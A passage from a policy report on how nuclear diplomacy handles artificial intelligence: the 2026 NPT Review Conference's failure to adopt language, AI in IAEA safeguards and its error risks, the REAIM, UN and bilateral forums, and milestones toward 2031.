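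Some experts think raising the subject does harm. Lindsay Rand of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Alvira quotes, warned in 2024 that official multilateral talks on AI and nuclear weapons could undermine consensus on reducing nuclear risks when it was "desperately needed". Alvira replies that leaving AI out to preserve agreement could make the treaty irrelevant to the risks it is supposed to address. The 2026 conference does not settle the disagreement. AI did not break consensus there, as Rand had feared it might, but perhaps only because those who wanted it included gave up first.

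### What Nakamitsu said

Nakamitsu seems to have doubted that the conference would deal with the subject. According to Inter Press Service's *‘Significant Stress’ as UN Prepares for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Conference* (2026), a reporter asked her on 24 April whether delegates would discuss military AI and nuclear weapons. She replied that AI in nuclear command was "beginning to be discussed on different platforms" and mentioned consultations in Geneva later in the year. The article adds that the NPT conference "may not be the forum" for the issue.

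Those last words are not in quotation marks, so they could be a paraphrase of Nakamitsu or the reporter's own conclusion. The primary source is the United Nations' 43-minute video, *Press Conference* (2026). UNifeed, the UN's video news service, released short extracts that day, but they leave out the answer on AI.

Even if the paraphrase is accurate, it reads more like a forecast than a recommendation. Nakamitsu's office had helped organise UNIDIR's *The nuclear–AI nexus* (2026), an online briefing in February on what AI means for each of the treaty's three pillars. As a forecast, the paraphrased remark was half right, since delegates did negotiate over AI for two weeks but were left with nothing to adopt.

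### Starting with safeguards

Alvira's more modest proposal is for the parties to start with technical uses of AI that few governments oppose, and to wait until relations improve before addressing AI in nuclear command. The main candidate is the use of AI in the IAEA's safeguards work.

The agency has good reason to want help, because its workload is growing as countries build new reactors but its regular budget is not. It had more than 1,300 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities in 2021, and it also collects satellite images, scientific papers, news reports and social media posts. Analysts do much of the work by hand, and they usually have time to study satellite images of only some facilities.

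According to Schiff and Ashtakala, the IAEA already uses machine learning to analyse public information, detect nuclear material and process large data sets, though many of the projects are at an early stage. It also has a floating robot, not yet fully autonomous, that checks spent fuel in storage pools. The robot records the faint blue glow that the fuel rods give off under water, so that inspectors can confirm the rods are what the operator declared. Alvira expects AI to help next with translating documents, finding the relevant parts of camera footage and spotting new construction in satellite images, though inspectors would still draw the conclusions.

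The software could make two kinds of mistake. It could flag something innocent, which would mainly waste inspectors' time. If it wrongly flagged one clip a week from each of 1,300 cameras, inspectors would have 67,600 false leads a year. It could also pass over footage of someone removing nuclear material, and perhaps nobody would look at that footage again. The agency could reduce this risk by having people check a random sample of what the software ignored.

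Inspectors usually have days or weeks to check a result, whereas a missile-warning crew has minutes, so safeguards are a much safer place to learn how AI fails. But a mistake could still be dangerous, because military action can follow a finding against a country. Israel attacked Iran the day after the IAEA's board found the country in breach of its obligations, though AI had no known part in that finding. A government accused partly on the basis of software would want to examine the program and its training data, which might contain confidential information about other countries' facilities. Alvira lists this among the unsolved problems, along with who would be accountable for an error.

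There is also a political difficulty, because many non-nuclear states do not want stronger inspections of their own facilities while the five recognized nuclear-weapon states make no progress on disarmament. Alvira acknowledges this and also suggests discussing the use of AI to verify disarmament. But the May 2026 drafts show the risk of this route, because language on technology's benefits ended up replacing the language on human control.

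### The other forums

| Forum | Who takes part | What it can produce | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT review | 191 parties, including five nuclear-armed states that accept its terms | A political document, by consensus | No document in May 2026 |
| General Assembly exchanges under Resolution 80/58 | Open to all UN members | A summary for the Assembly's First Committee | No consensus in June 2026; United States absent |
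| REAIM summits | Any government that wants to come; 85 in 2026 | A voluntary declaration | No clause on nuclear weapons in February 2026 |
| Talks among the five nuclear-weapon states | China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States | Whatever they agree in private | No common statement on AI |
| US-Chinese channel | Two governments | Leaders' statements, perhaps site visits | Human-control pledge in 2024, not renewed in 2026 |
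| US-Russian channel | Two governments | Possibly a treaty with inspections | Nothing on AI |

The General Assembly's talks have the widest membership but the weakest mandate. According to UNODA, Resolution 80/58 asked only for a three-day meeting at which states could share views, followed by "a written factual summary". The meeting took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that delegates mostly discussed conventional war, but that many insisted people must make any decision on nuclear use. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and delegates broadly agreed only that more talks would be useful.

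*AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), suggests that these exchanges could grow into a single permanent forum for military AI, but that this would probably be difficult because the great powers are reluctant to make rules together. Russia's behaviour supports this. In November, Kommersant reported that another General Assembly committee had approved, by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions, a Russian resolution on governing AI. The text leaves out military uses, so Russia evidently accepts a role for the UN in AI as long as that role does not extend to Russia's armed forces.

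REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. Unlike the UN exchanges, it has produced a text that covers nuclear weapons, called the Seoul blueprint, in 2024. By South Korea's count, 63 states supported it. REAIM has no legal power, but it can supply language to a forum with more authority. In 2025, South Korea took the blueprint's clause on human control to the NPT's preparatory meeting and called for all five nuclear-weapon states to endorse it.

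But support for REAIM has since fallen. The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4–5 February 2026. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed its 20 principles. The list later published in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names, including France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, which is still well below Seoul's total.

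The summit's expert commission had recommended a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, but the declaration omits the subject. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) finds this unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the United States had accepted a clause on the subject in Seoul. The summit also ended without any sign of whether there would be another.

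The smaller channels have the opposite problem. The five nuclear-weapon states could discuss details they would never reveal to 191 parties, and the United States tried to put AI on their agenda in March 2023, according to Alvira. But Russia has ruled out working on risk reduction in that group. The US-Chinese channel has produced the only promise China's leader has made jointly with a rival, but it lapses easily when presidents change. The United States and Russia have the most experience of inspecting each other's forces, but as of early December 2026 they had no formal negotiations under way.

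REAIM's expert commission argued in a report published by the Dutch research institute HCSS that the forums can reinforce one another if governments coordinate them. The nuclear rivals would have to work out the technical limits on AI in nuclear command among themselves. The General Assembly could bring in the four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, and at NPT meetings, members could require the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states to report on what they had done. This would add detail to existing national reports rather than create a new commitment.

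### Why autonomous weapons are a separate track

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and does not cover nuclear weapons. Delegates there mainly discuss whether weapons that find and attack targets by themselves can be used in line with the laws of war. In nuclear command, though, the more likely danger is that a person gives the order to launch because of misleading information from software.

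This separation leaves a gap, because a treaty limited to conventional weapons would not cover Russia's Poseidon drone, which is nuclear-armed and might operate autonomously.

The Geneva talks also show how long it can take to agree on terms. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in September that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, 12 years after discussions began. In November, Guterres urged the convention's review conference to move towards a binding agreement, according to Inter Press Service's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that delegates agreed to keep talking but made no firm commitment to limit the weapons.

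### The timetable to 2031

NPT parties normally hold a preparatory meeting in each of the three years before a Review Conference. The next conference is due in 2031, so the preparatory meetings fall in 2028, 2029 and 2030, and there is no regular NPT meeting in 2027. However, the General Assembly's First Committee meets every autumn, and the five nuclear-weapon states can talk at any time.

The parties will also have to decide whether to change how they negotiate. According to an automated summary by Citizen Portal, a website that tracks public meetings, Viet suggested after the conference that future presidents could issue a first draft early and limit the length of speeches, as he did. Alvira proposes a standing mandate to assess scientific developments that affect the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has a scientific advisory board, so this would not be radical. Such a mandate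 could at least give diplomats a shared account of what AI does in nuclear command before they argue about the wording of a rule.

The first useful test will come in 2028. The NPT will have achieved something no other forum has if all five nuclear-weapon states submit reports on which warning and planning tasks they give to AI, and then answer questions about them. Merely repeating that humans make the final decision would add nothing to their existing pledges.

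Outside the treaty, it would count as success if India or Pakistan voted for human control in the General Assembly, since both abstained in 2025 while agreeing with the principle. It would also count if the United States and China renewed their pledge and extended it to warning systems, or agreed to test an inspection. Any of these could happen before 2031, and the next Review Conference could then ask the remaining nuclear-weapon states to match it, which would be easier than writing a rule from scratch in four weeks.
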